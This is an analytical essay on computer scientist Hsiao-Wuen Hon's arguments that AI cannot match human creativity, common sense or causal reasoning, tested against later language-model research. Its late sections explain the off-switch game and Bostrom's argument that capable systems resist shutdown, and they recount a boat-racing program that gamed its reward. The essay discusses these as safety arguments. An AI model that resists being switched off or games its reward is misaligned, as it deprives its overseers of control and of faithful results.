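# Hsiao-Wuen Hon on the limits of deep learning and AI

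## Hon's career and his case for human creativity, 2015 to early 2017

Hsiao-Wuen Hon (洪小文) is a computer scientist who became known for his work in speech recognition and ran Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research laboratory in Beijing, from 2007 to 2021. Since the mid-2010s he has told audiences in Chinese and English that artificial intelligence extends human intelligence and cannot replace it. He builds AI systems himself and openly admires them. Between 2015 and early 2017 he based his case mainly on human creativity. He made his fuller arguments about common sense, causes and consciousness later.

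### From speech recognition to Microsoft Research Asia

Hon took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh under Raj Reddy, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and a former student of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". Hon's thesis dealt with speech recognisers that need no retraining for each new list of words. Koh Buck Song, a Singaporean author who interviewed Hon for Microsoft's *Asia Vision Series*, dates an "AI winter", a period when funders lost interest in the field, to 1986 to 1992. Those are almost exactly the years of Hon's doctorate.

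He then led work on a Chinese dictation product at Apple, and in 1995 he joined Microsoft Research, which had fewer than forty people at the time, as he recalled on the Microsoft Research Podcast (2018). According to a speaker's biography in the Chinese University of Hong Kong's notice *Workshop on “Are we ready for the age of AI?”* (2015), he moved to Microsoft Research Asia as deputy managing director in 2004, became managing director in 2007 and became chairman of Microsoft's Asia-Pacific R&D Group in 2014. Microsoft announced his promotion to managing director on 30 October 2007. Between 2005 and 2007 he also founded and ran the centre that developed Microsoft's search products for the region.

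Lidong Zhou succeeded Hon at the laboratory in 2021. Liu (2021), in *Microsoft Research Asia Promotes Scientist Zhou Lidong to President*, reported the change on 27 July, the day it was announced, and Microsoft (2021) published an English notice on 2 August. Hon kept the regional R&D post for a time; Microsoft's *Leadership team* now lists Yongdong Wang in it. Hon retired from Microsoft in 2024, according to the proxy statement of Ambarella (2026), a chip firm on whose board he sits. Microsoft's own biography of him gives no leaving date but counts a 28-year career, which is compatible with 2024. He was a serving executive when he made his remarks in 2015, 2016 and early 2017.

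### What deep learning could do by 2016

Deep learning, the method behind most of the excitement about AI in those years, trains many-layered neural networks on data so that they learn patterns no one has written down as rules. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network repeatedly produces an answer for an example, a program measures the error, and each weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor who once worked at Microsoft, gave an example in a lecture that CUHK's *Newsletter No. 536* describes. A network trained on enough pictures of food learns to sort "hot dog" from "not hot dog" without anyone explaining what a hot dog is.

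Deep learning had worked first on sound and pictures. In a televised debate in March 2016, Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the Chinese speech company iFlytek, dated the proof of this to 2011, according to the organisers' summary, Boao Forum for Asia's *机器人与人工智能* (2016) ("Robots and Artificial Intelligence"). Liu also said that AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol earlier that month, combined a deep network with a decision model and had learned from about 160,000 games, or some 30 million positions. Microsoft had software that translated Skype calls as people spoke, and an app that described photographs aloud to blind users.

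Hon's favourite example was Xiaoice (小冰), a chatbot from his own laboratory. Earlier chatbots such as ELIZA had stayed in the lab, he told Asian Scientist's *The AI Spring Is Coming* (2017); his team had instead mined real conversations from social networks and then gone on improving the program with what its users typed. He put the users in China and Japan at well over 40 million and the average chat at more than 20 exchanges, against two or three, five at the most, between friends on a messaging app. The figures are his own. They also measure how long people will keep talking, which is no test of whether the program has any internal model of what they are talking about. (Koh dates the launch to 2015, but Hon's remark in January 2017 that Xiaoice was a little over two years old points to 2014.)

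### How the argument took shape

In 2015 Hon was giving a talk titled "Age of AI". Its abstract appears almost word for word in the Hong Kong notice, for 19 November, and on the China Computer Federation's speaker page, *洪小文*. The abstract lists tasks that people once took as signs of human-level intelligence, including conversation, master-level chess and interpreting images. It describes great improvement in all of them and announces a forecast for the next five to ten years. It makes no case for human superiority, though Hon may well have said more in the talk. At about the same time, *At Microsoft Research Asia, artificial intelligence is informing, and informed by, the human experience*, by the company writer Allison Linn, reported his view that AI would augment human tasks and experiences, not replace them. The article paraphrases Hon and gives no argument for this view.

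Hon was already making his case for human creativity at the Boao debate on 24 March 2016. According to the forum's summary, which is not a transcript, he began by granting that machines could now teach themselves (自我学习, "self-learning"). He praised the driverless car, saying that it has cameras on every side, as well as sonar and radar, and constantly measures its distance from the surrounding traffic, while a human driver can look ahead and behind at best. He also thought it quite normal for a person to lose a board game to a program that can practise against itself.

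He then distinguished learning, which he held was comparatively easy to build, from creativity (创造力), which he considered the cleverest gift people have. He said that "computers' algorithms all come from humans" (计算机的算法全部来自于人类). Setting aside whether a machine could create an algorithm, he argued, people cannot even predict which algorithm they themselves will think of tomorrow. Since the ability to learn does not bring creativity with it, he saw no need to worry about computers being smarter than people. Later in the debate, he said humans had an "unshakeable lead" (无可撼动的领先地位) in creativity. According to the same sentence of the summary, people already trail machines in 算法 ("algorithms"), which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument unless he meant carrying algorithms out.

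Others on the stage disagreed on this point. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought the final purpose of AI was to do its own programming, with one robot writing the code for another. He agreed that AlphaGo was a single-purpose program and that the human brain could pick up new games without anyone adjusting it, but he expected AI to overcome that advantage soon. Yuan Hui, founder of a chatbot company, expected robots to become self-aware sooner or later. Wang Xiaochuan, head of the search firm Sogou, had predicted that AlphaGo would win 5–0 but sided with Hon, arguing that machines could never have the morality and feeling that humans formed in the struggle to survive and reproduce.

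Hon's most interesting argument for human creativity comes from a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 21 April, almost certainly in 2016, four weeks after Boao. The mathematics department organised it, and students from various departments attended. The university's *微软全球资深副总裁洪小文博士做客清华* ("Microsoft's Dr Hon visits Tsinghua") omits the year, but it gives Hon a senior title that he received in October 2015, and the lecture has the same four-part name as his talk that November. According to the university's summary, Hon told the students that AI and big data had done a great deal to shorten the work of research. He said human intellect, by contrast, shows itself in judgement and creativity, in being able to produce new ideas and judgements even "when there is no data" (没有数据的时候), which AI and big data had "no way of handling" (没有办法处理). The article ends by quoting him directly. He proposed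 renaming AI "Augmented Intelligence" (增强智能), which would keep the initials, and said that "only human plus machine equals superman" (人加机器才等于超人).

In his interview with Koh, Hon turned this into a formula, AI + HI (artificial plus human intelligence), which he also calls augmented intelligence. He told Koh that computers are "the best-ever left brain", good for logic and rationality, and humans are "the best-ever right brain", which supplies creativity, judgement and wisdom. The hemispheres are only a figure of speech here. He drew the practical lesson that people should leave data crunching to the machine, since nobody would race a computer to work out the square root of 2. The interview is also undated, but mid-2016 is a fairly safe estimate. The index page of Microsoft's *Asia Vision Series* (2016), which lists all three parts, is dated 14 July 2016, though parts could have been added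 later, and the interview describes Microsoft's 2016 release of its chatbot-building tools as recent.

In November he gave a talk for students on the subject at a conference in Seoul that drew more than 1,700 people, by Microsoft's count. Hon (2016), in the abstract for *Co-Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence*, promises examples of "human like capabilities" in machines, followed by the areas of creativity and judgement in which people excel. He adds that using the tools properly requires knowing what they cannot do. His published abstract from a year earlier covered only the progress.

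Hon had products to promote when he said all this. He told Koh, on Microsoft's website, that AI "is like a guardian angel", and imagined for Linn a search engine that would become "your chatting buddy". He told Asian Scientist that he wanted to "democratize AI" through cloud services that Microsoft sells. An executive selling AI has an obvious interest in calming the public, but he has just as much interest in overselling the technology, and saying that machines cannot create is an odd way to sell them. His motives have no bearing on whether his arguments are sound.

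### Creativity, will and the word "always"

Hon tended not to distinguish between the claims that machines lack creativity, that they lack a will of their own, and that humans will always be smarter. One of these claims could be true and another false. A program might invent things without wanting anything, or it might do most intellectual work better than people without anyone calling it creative. Each claim therefore needs its own support, and Hon supported some better than others.

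Hon's two main reasons for saying that machines lack creativity were that algorithms come from humans and that humans can think without data. AlphaGo shows that the first reason depends on what counts as the algorithm. People wrote the procedure by which it learned, but they did not write its moves, and its programmers could not have played them. If the test of creativity is that one cannot foresee one's own next idea, AlphaGo's makers were similarly unable to foresee its next move. Hon could reply that inventing the learning procedure was the creative act and that no machine had done it. That was reasonable in 2016, but it described only the state of the field at the time. Hon had expressly set aside whether a machine could ever do it, while Goertzel said that one would.

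Hon's point about data is better, if "no data" means no data on the question at hand. That is the more plausible reading, since taken literally the phrase would rule out people as well. An engineer with a new idea for a bridge draws on decades of seeing, reading and instruction. A person can come to a sensible judgement about a case without precedent, whereas a network that has learned only from examples of one task has nothing to go on outside them. That was a good description of the systems of the day, such as a network trained only to recognise hot dogs. Later systems can also test the claim, because it does not cover a network whose training data are as broad as an educated person's reading, or broader.

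To support his claim about will, Hon told Koh that "a machine by itself is like a dead horse" and that unless someone programs it, "it can't do anything." Koh adds, without quotation marks, that there is no proof that anyone can program consciousness into a machine, and that a malicious machine would be a reflection on the morals of its human makers. Hon had earlier said at Boao that Xiaoice can cheer up a user in low spirits only because people had "edited" that in (人类编辑进去的). Human consciousness, he argued, is beyond anyone else's control and sometimes beyond one's own.

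Much of this is hard to dispute for a chatbot of 2016, and an absence of proof does leave the burden on those who expect conscious machines. But the argument relies heavily on the word "program". Hon told Asian Scientist that Xiaoice learned from masses of real conversations, so "edited in" describes its replies only loosely. People chose the data and the method, but no editor composed most of what it said. The dead horse comparison also concerns where a machine's activity starts. Once someone has started it, a driverless car makes thousands of decisions that no programmer made in advance, and whether those decisions are good is a separate question from whether the car has a will. Hon read Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as rules for humans, not machines. That reading addresses who should answer for a harm but gives little guidance on how likely the harm is.

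The claim that humans will always be smarter is the boldest of the three and has the least support. It is also the least certain to be in Hon's own words, since in the interview "always" appears in a sentence of Koh's. That sentence presents the sensors of driverless cars as proof of how much smarter humans are than their robots. The argument is weak, because people have long built chess programs that beat their builders, and Hon himself had said at Boao that the car watches the road better than the driver does. The only remaining support is humans' lead in creativity, so the claim is only as strong as the case for that lead.

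Hon himself came close to stating another difficulty with his claim. He told Asian Scientist that as a schoolboy he admired people who could do quick sums in their heads. Everyone thought they were very intelligent, but nobody thinks so now that computers can calculate. He took this as a gain in self-knowledge, and it may be one. But if people stop counting each skill as intelligence once a machine acquires it, humans will stay ahead whatever machines do, and the claim no longer predicts anything.

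In that same interview, published in question-and-answer form on 3 January 2017, Hon was more careful than Koh's paraphrase suggests. He said AI systems were already better than human experts in many narrow fields, and gave AlphaGo as an example. They had not defeated human intelligence "at the philosophical level", he said, because people have general intelligence: they know a bit of everything and can create some things. He added that scientists were working very hard on a machine that could recognise objects and also listen, learn and create. "I think it will be a long time before AI can catch up," he said. This implies that AI would eventually catch up, including in the ability to create. Hon did not say, in the words that are certainly his, that humans would always lead.

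## What Hon said machines lack, and why he did not fear them, 2017 to 2021

Over the next three years, Hon said more about what AI would need to catch up with people. He also explained further why he did not fear AI, arguing that a machine has no life to defend and no consciousness.

### A ranking of mental abilities

Hon was due to speak on 19 October 2017 at a conference in Harbin that his laboratory ran with the Harbin Institute of Technology. His abstract, in Microsoft Research's *2017年“二十一世纪的计算”学术研讨会* (2024) ("Computing in the 21st Century 2017"), distinguishes two situations in which a machine might learn. In one, the teaching signals and the measure of success are clear, while in the other, success is a matter of opinion and the program has to learn from feedback in the real world. A game of Go has a clear winner, for example, but there is no agreed way to score a poem or a piece of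 advice.

The abstract also previewed work from Hon's laboratory that reduces the need for examples made by people. One method, dual learning, pairs two translation programs that run in opposite directions. The first turns an English sentence into Chinese and the second turns it back, and the closer the result is to the original, the higher both programs score. Another method lets a program generate its own training data. DeepMind, the Google laboratory behind AlphaGo, published an example of this in *Nature* on the day of the conference. Its AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go alone, learned by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. This result is a problem for the view that AI can only learn from what humans have already done, but it fits Hon's distinction because a game of Go has a clear winner.

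Two months later, on 15 December, Hon gave a talk on AI + HI at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. According to HKUST's *Microsoft’s talk on “Co-Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence”* (2017), he explained step by step what he called an "Intelligence Hierarchy", which rises from computation and memory through perception, cognition and creativity to wisdom. The university's account does not record which levels he thought machines had reached. His other remarks leave little doubt that he thought they had reached the lowest levels, and that creativity and wisdom belonged to people. Cognition is harder to place, since the word can mean anything from answering a question correctly to understanding what it is about.

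Hon entertained the audience with poems, lyrics and songs by Xiaoice. The dean of engineering, Tim Cheng, then gave Xiaoice a photograph of Hon's slide of the hierarchy, had it compose a poem on the subject, and read the poem aloud at the end. People laughed, and HKUST put "write" in quotation marks. But the poem poses a problem for the hierarchy. Few people would have credited Xiaoice with much cognition, so if its poem was creative, a machine can reach a higher level while missing a lower one. Otherwise, the hierarchy needs a standard for creativity beyond producing a new poem.

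The top level, wisdom, has the same problem. Hon told the Microsoft Research Podcast in November 2018 that he did not think he was qualified to define it, beyond giving people wise advice. Without a clearer definition, nobody can check whether a machine has reached that level.

He was firmer about creativity on 11 April 2018, in a session at Boao on putting AI to practical use. The Boao Forum's *让人工智能“落地”* (2018) ("Bringing AI down to earth") is the organisers' summary, so the wording may not be his. According to the summary, Hon saw no evidence that machine intelligence would surpass humans "soon" (很快), observed that the definition of intelligence keeps changing, and proposed the capacity to innovate (创新力) as the standard. This improves on his earlier position, because a fixed standard makes it possible to show that the claim of human superiority is false. He still thought machines fell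 short because people write all the programs.

Dan Vahdat, who ran the British health-technology company Medopad, disagreed with him there. He argued that the brain is clever because it has so many neurons, that engineers could build digital ones, and that machines would therefore overtake people unless the two joined together. Vahdat's argument shows at most that machines could overtake people in principle, and Hon's claim, qualified by "soon", is compatible with that. They differed mainly on how much weight to give a possibility with no date.

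### Answering "what" but not "why"

Hon made his most specific criticism of deep learning on the podcast, which Microsoft released on 7 November 2018. He said that "most of AI today is a black box" and that it could solve "the what problem" but not "the why problem". In his view, researchers had barely begun to address the why problem and had made no significant progress on it.

John Hopcroft, a Turing Award winner on the Harbin programme, had expressed a similar view, writing in his abstract that little was known about why deep learning worked so well. But "why" can mean several things. A doctor may ask why a network marked a particular scan as suspicious, which calls for an explanation of the output. Or she may ask why the patient is ill and whether a drug would help, which calls for causal reasoning, or working out what would happen if something were changed. Hon's phrase "black box" suggests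 the first kind of question, and he did not go on to discuss causes. Solving one problem would not solve the other. Engineers could trace every step of a network and find that it relied on a mere correlation, a statistical link that does not show that one thing causes another.

The difference matters for a use of AI that Hon favoured. In an earlier Microsoft interview, Koh reported Hon's belief that correlations in data on patients' genes and habits would lead to personalised treatment. Correlations can help with that, but they can also point to the wrong treatment. A well-known example, which is not Hon's, comes from a 1986 study of kidney-stone operations in the *British Medical Journal*. Charig and colleagues compared open surgery with a keyhole method, which removes the stone through a small puncture.

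| Size of stone | Open surgery: successes | Keyhole method: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than the keyhole method for both small and large stones, yet worse overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises because large stones are harder to treat by either method, and 263 of the 350 open operations were for large stones, compared with only 80 of the 350 keyhole ones. A program that learned only from the overall totals would recommend the keyhole method to everybody.

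A fairer comparison asks how each method would have done if all 700 patients had received it. Of those patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, so the estimated success rates are:

- open surgery: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833
- keyhole method: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on probability and causes, writes the general rule as P(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | treatment, size) × P(size), summed over stone sizes. The "do" means that someone gives the treatment rather than just observing it.

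Splitting the patients by stone size gives the right answer only if no other factor affected both the choice of operation and the outcome. That is doubtful, since most of the open operations took place in the 1970s and the keyhole ones in the 1980s. The table alone also can't establish that size is the right thing to split by. If the researchers had grouped patients by the size of the fragments left after the operation, the same arithmetic would have hidden part of the effect they were trying to measure. To choose correctly, one has to know that the stone's size came before the surgeon's decision and influenced it.

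Pearl made this the centre of his criticism of AI in *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie. He described three levels of causal thinking: seeing, doing and imagining how things might have gone otherwise. He placed deep learning at the lowest level. These levels have a firmer basis than Hon's hierarchy because there is a mathematical argument for separating them. Without some assumption about what causes what, no amount of observation can in general establish what an action would do. Hon gave no comparable argument that a system good at perception cannot reach creativity.

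Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, listed ten limits in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in January 2018. Hon's complaints match two of them, the hunger for data and the lack of transparency. Marcus also listed the failure to tell causes from correlations and the difficulty of reasoning with common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without stating it. Common sense did not come up in Hon's podcast interview. Both Marcus and Pearl thought the gaps could be closed, Marcus by combining networks with explicit rules and Pearl by giving machines causal models. Their criticisms support what Hon said about the systems of 2018, but not the idea that humans will always stay ahead of machines. Hon himself said on the podcast that researchers had to keep working on the problem of "why".

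Hon used Einstein to illustrate his older point about ideas without data. He said Einstein had worked with "zero data" and that modern instruments could only just detect his waves a century later. Hon meant gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein predicted in 1916. Einstein did have some data. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein used the discrepancy to check his own. Hon also said "small data", which is more accurate. He was right about that, because no neural network of 2018 could have derived so general a theory from so few observations.

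Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, described machines' lack of understanding more sharply than Hon did, in an abstract for a conference that Hon's laboratory held in Beijing on 6 and 7 November 2018. In the abstract, which appears in Microsoft Research's *2018年“二十一世纪的计算”学术研讨会暨微软教育峰会* (2024), he wrote that current systems did not seem to understand their training data nearly as well as humans do. He meant that they lacked an internal model of what the data were about. He also argued that machines could not come to understand language from text alone, and would have to act in the world and learn about the world and its words together. That prediction can be tested on later models trained mainly on text. Microsoft's publicity used the word "understand" more loosely at about this time. *The art of augmentation*, a feature about Hon, reported that the company's software had outdone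 humans in a contest that measures machines' "ability to understand" a passage. The contest scored answers to questions, so it measured correct behaviour.

### Hype and an old fear

Hon thought some of what people said about AI was exaggerated. He told the podcast that some researchers worried that inflated expectations would bring on another AI winter and joked that the present might be the "AI autumn". He thought the technology had limits, but that its use in business was real and would continue. Raj Reddy, his former doctoral supervisor, was blunter in the abstract for the Beijing conference, complaining of hype and misinformation in the media and saying that robots would not take over the world.

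Hon gave his fullest answer to that fear in *The art of augmentation*. The feature is undated but probably comes from autumn 2019, since it mentions a recent mahjong program, which Microsoft announced in August 2019, and links to an article on a book by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that came out that September. Hon recalled that he had once worried about machines becoming smarter than people, and mentioned watching *Terminator 2*. As he learned more about AI and the good it could do, he stopped worrying "in that way".

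He then pointed to a 1950 *Time* magazine cover that showed a Harvard computer, the Mark III, with the question "Can man build a superman?" Hon said most people then hardly knew what a computer was, yet they were already having today's argument. In his view, people accept machines that are stronger or faster than they are, but some will always worry about smarter ones.

This shows that the fear can flourish without any evidence, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger itself. The Mark III could not learn, and the people who worried about it were wrong for reasons that might not apply to a later machine. There is also good reason to treat intelligence differently from strength. A bulldozer is stronger than its driver, but the driver still decides where it goes, while a machine that is better at deciding could take over the decisions too.

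Hon also said in the feature, "Maybe one day, someone will work out how AI writes its own algorithms," but he did not see it happening at the time. This is more careful than his usual flat statement that algorithms come from people, but it was also close to being out of date. In March 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published *AutoML-Zero*, a program that assembled learning procedures at random from basic mathematical operations, kept the ones that scored best, and repeatedly altered them. It arrived at small neural networks and the standard method for training them. People had chosen the operations, the tasks and the scoring, so Hon could still say that "everything starts with us", although no person had written the resulting procedures.

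### Consciousness and control

On the podcast, Hon said that people have DNA, which drives them to survive and to fight for their genes, while a machine has no life and no such drive. He again traced harmful machines to "a bad human designer" and concluded that society should regulate the humans and not worry about the machine. His reasons for not fearing machines had little to do with their intelligence.

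In the feature, Hon built an argument on his earlier remark that consciousness cannot be controlled. Microsoft paraphrased him as doubting that science would ever come close to a machine that could think for itself without input from people, since that would mean replicating human consciousness, which would be hard if not impossible. "If something has consciousness, you cannot control it," he said, and he asked why anyone would build a machine that would not listen or obey. It might be interesting in a film, he said, "but in reality, what's the point?"

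Each step is open to question. People do partly control conscious beings, such as dogs and employees, though never completely. Some researchers do see a point in building conscious machines. The programme of Hon's 2018 conference listed a talk by Lenore Blum, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, about designing machines that would "truly experience (as opposed to simulate)" joy and pain. Companies may also build things they cannot fully control, either for profit or because a rival will otherwise build them.

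Even if Hon was right about all of this and nobody ever builds a conscious machine, that would not guarantee that the machines people do build will stay under control, because machines without consciousness might escape it too. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. He also argued that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help a system achieve nearly any goal. Neither argument depends on the system feeling or experiencing anything.

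Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same reply in *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, around the time of the feature. He wrote that what matters is "competence, not consciousness". His example directly counters Hon's point about DNA. A robot sent to fetch coffee has no instinct for survival, but it cannot fetch the coffee if someone turns it off. If it is capable enough to foresee this, it has a reason to stop people from turning it off.

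Russell and three colleagues had already given a simple mathematical version in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a human. It can go ahead, or wait and let the human allow the action or switch the robot off. Going ahead has the expected value E[U]. If the human judges correctly, waiting has the expected value E[max(U, 0)], because the human stops every harmful action. If the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 and a 40% chance to its being worth −10, going ahead is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 6, so the robot does better to let the human decide. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, both choices are worth 10, and even a slight drawback to waiting makes it better to ignore the human. Whether the robot accepts control depends on how its makers have set up its goals and its uncertainty about them, not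 on whether it is conscious.

A mild case of the underlying problem had already occurred in 2016, when OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded the program for points, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The boat kept circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing. This was harmless and far from a catastrophe, but it happened without any malice from the designers or intent to disobey in the program.

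Others shared Hon's view on survival. In September 2019 Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Scientific American* that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. They may well be right that machines will not want power for its own sake. But Russell's robot resists being switched off because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off, and that requires no desire for power.

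The podcast's host, Gretchen Huizinga, came close to this objection when she suggested that the designer might have meant well and someone else might have misused the result. Hon replied that the problem was still people. The boat's designers did choose the wrong reward, but rules against bad intentions do not prevent honest mistakes. Microsoft's AI principles, which the feature lists, come closer to addressing the problem than Hon's argument does because they include reliability and safety as well as accountability.

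The remaining point in Hon's favour was that machines in 2019 were not yet capable enough to make any of this pressing. Russell largely agreed. He thought several breakthroughs were still missing, including a real command of language and common sense, and declined to say when they would come.

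## How the claims compare with large-model results, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, sixteen months after Microsoft named Hon's successor at the laboratory. It ran on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason. Hon had based his views on much narrower systems. Language models are a much harder test of most of his claims because they are trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, on nearly every subject.

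### Everyday knowledge and unfamiliar problems

In 2017 Hon said that AI had not beaten human intelligence, partly because people know a bit of everything. That reason would no longer support his claim if a program answered questions about everyday objects and situations as well as ordinary people do.

In October 2025 Tyler Chang, Catherine Arnett and more than 300 other researchers published *Global PIQA*, a test of practical common sense in over 100 languages and dialects. Each question describes a goal and offers two ways of reaching it, only one of which would work. For example, a question in the older English test it was modeled on asks how to lift out an egg yolk with a water bottle. The correct answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, and the wrong answer is to keep pushing instead of letting go. That November Google reported a score of 93.4% for its Gemini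 3 Pro model, compared with 50% for guessing. Chang and colleagues also found accuracy up to 37 points lower in languages with little written material. A child who speaks one of those languages knows how everyday objects behave. The gap may reflect poor command of the language more than a lack of practical knowledge, but the scores alone do not separate the two.

SimpleBench, by the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, is harder. In one of its 200 or so questions, someone drops ice cubes into a frying pan minute by minute while an egg cooks, and the reader has to say how many whole cubes remain. The answer is none, because ice melts in a hot pan, though the question looks like arithmetic. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% about a year later. Nine people provide only a rough baseline, but by the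 end of 2025 models had closed about four fifths of the gap between o1-preview's score and the human average. Common sense no longer clearly separates people from models on written questions. Neither test covers physical tasks, such as a robot cracking the egg.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of small video games in which everyday knowledge is little help. The games come without instructions, so players have to find out by trial what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. Poor scores by AI models would support the point made at Boao in 2016 that people, unlike AlphaGo, can pick up new games unaided. The leading models scored under 1% in March, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November, so the March scores did not show a lasting limit of the technology. Like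 Go, the games have fixed rules and a definite end, so a high score is not evidence about tasks where people disagree on what success is.

### Recalling causes and inferring them

Hon's complaint that AI had not solved "the why problem" can mean that it lacked causal reasoning. Only correct answers that a model works out for cases nobody has written about would count against this claim. A correct answer to a familiar causal question, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, may come from the model's training text.

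Large models were good at recall early on. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, gave GPT-4 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature and asked which causes which. They reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time, 13 points better than the best earlier method. The earlier methods had analysed measurements of the variables, whereas GPT-4 was given only their names. This recall is useful because a model trained on text about surgery can supply the kind of fact that was missing from the kidney-stone table.

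In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested models on questions that use letters instead of named variables. For example, if A and C are correlated, B and C are correlated, A and B are unrelated, and no other variable is involved, then A and B must both cause C. If C caused both, or if one caused C and C caused the other, A and B would also be correlated. Jin and colleagues graded the answers by F1 score, which is high only if a model accepts the valid conclusions and rejects the false ones. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, against 20 for random guessing. In 2025 Wentao Sun, João Paulo Nogueira and Alonso Silva tested Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering, and it scored 33. When they had it draw up a structured map of the variables first, its score rose to 48.

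Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues tested a harder kind of causal reasoning in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), using short computer programs with hidden values. A simple case would be a program that adds a hidden number to its input and has returned 10 for an input of 3. To work out what it would have returned for an input of 5, one must first infer that the hidden number was 7 and then rerun the program to get 12. Accuracy for strong models of the time, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, fell by 25 to 40% when the question changed from "what happens if" to "what would have happened if", the upper two of Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning.

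Hon was therefore more accurate about inferring causes than about everyday knowledge, at least up to 2025. But these models are more than a year old, and Vashishtha and colleagues also found that rewarding smaller models for correct answers improved their reasoning on kinds of problems they had not been trained on, so the weakness looks more like a gap in training than a fixed limit of neural networks.

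### Looking inside a model

Benchmarks measure understanding only in the sense of correct behaviour. To test for understanding in the sense of an internal model of the subject, researchers have to look inside what Hon called the black box. Finding only memorised pairs of words there would support his doubts, while finding that an answer depended on the right intermediate facts would count against them.

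Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published such a study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in March 2025. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The second network's units, called features, tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers could then chart which features set off which others for a given prompt.

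The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". On the chart, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". To check that the middle step mattered, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the features and the answer, because changing the features changed the answer. The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, so the model was partly reasoning in two steps and partly recalling a familiar pair.

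The result is evidence against the strongest form of Yoshua Bengio's 2018 prediction that machines could not come to understand language from text alone, at least for facts about places. It also answers some, but far from all, of Hon's complaint about explanations. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the one. But the chart showed one route estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit, so a model's own explanation evidently can't replace examining how it computed the answer.

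Three months later Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which seemed to support the opposite conclusion. They tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero with more. As they neared that point they wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the full procedure for solving the puzzle made little difference.

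Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Apple had required the models to write out every move, which for large puzzles exceeded their output limit, and some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would solve the tower with 15 discs, the models he tried wrote one. Even without an output limit, accuracy could collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of solving a tower of n discs perfectly is 0.999^(2^n − 1), which is 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve.

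Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran the disputed puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Given only solvable river crossings, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when the researchers let them work in stages. Apple had therefore found a real weakness but exaggerated it. That weakness fits poorly with Hon's picture, in which the computer is "the best-ever left brain" and people supply the ideas, because these models could write the procedure but could not reliably carry out the steps themselves. Neither the Apple study nor Anthropic's provides evidence about conscious understanding.

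### New ideas and algorithms

Hon claims that all algorithms come from humans and that machines are helpless without data. A useful algorithm that no person had devised would count against the first claim, and an answer to a question that nobody had answered before would count against the second.

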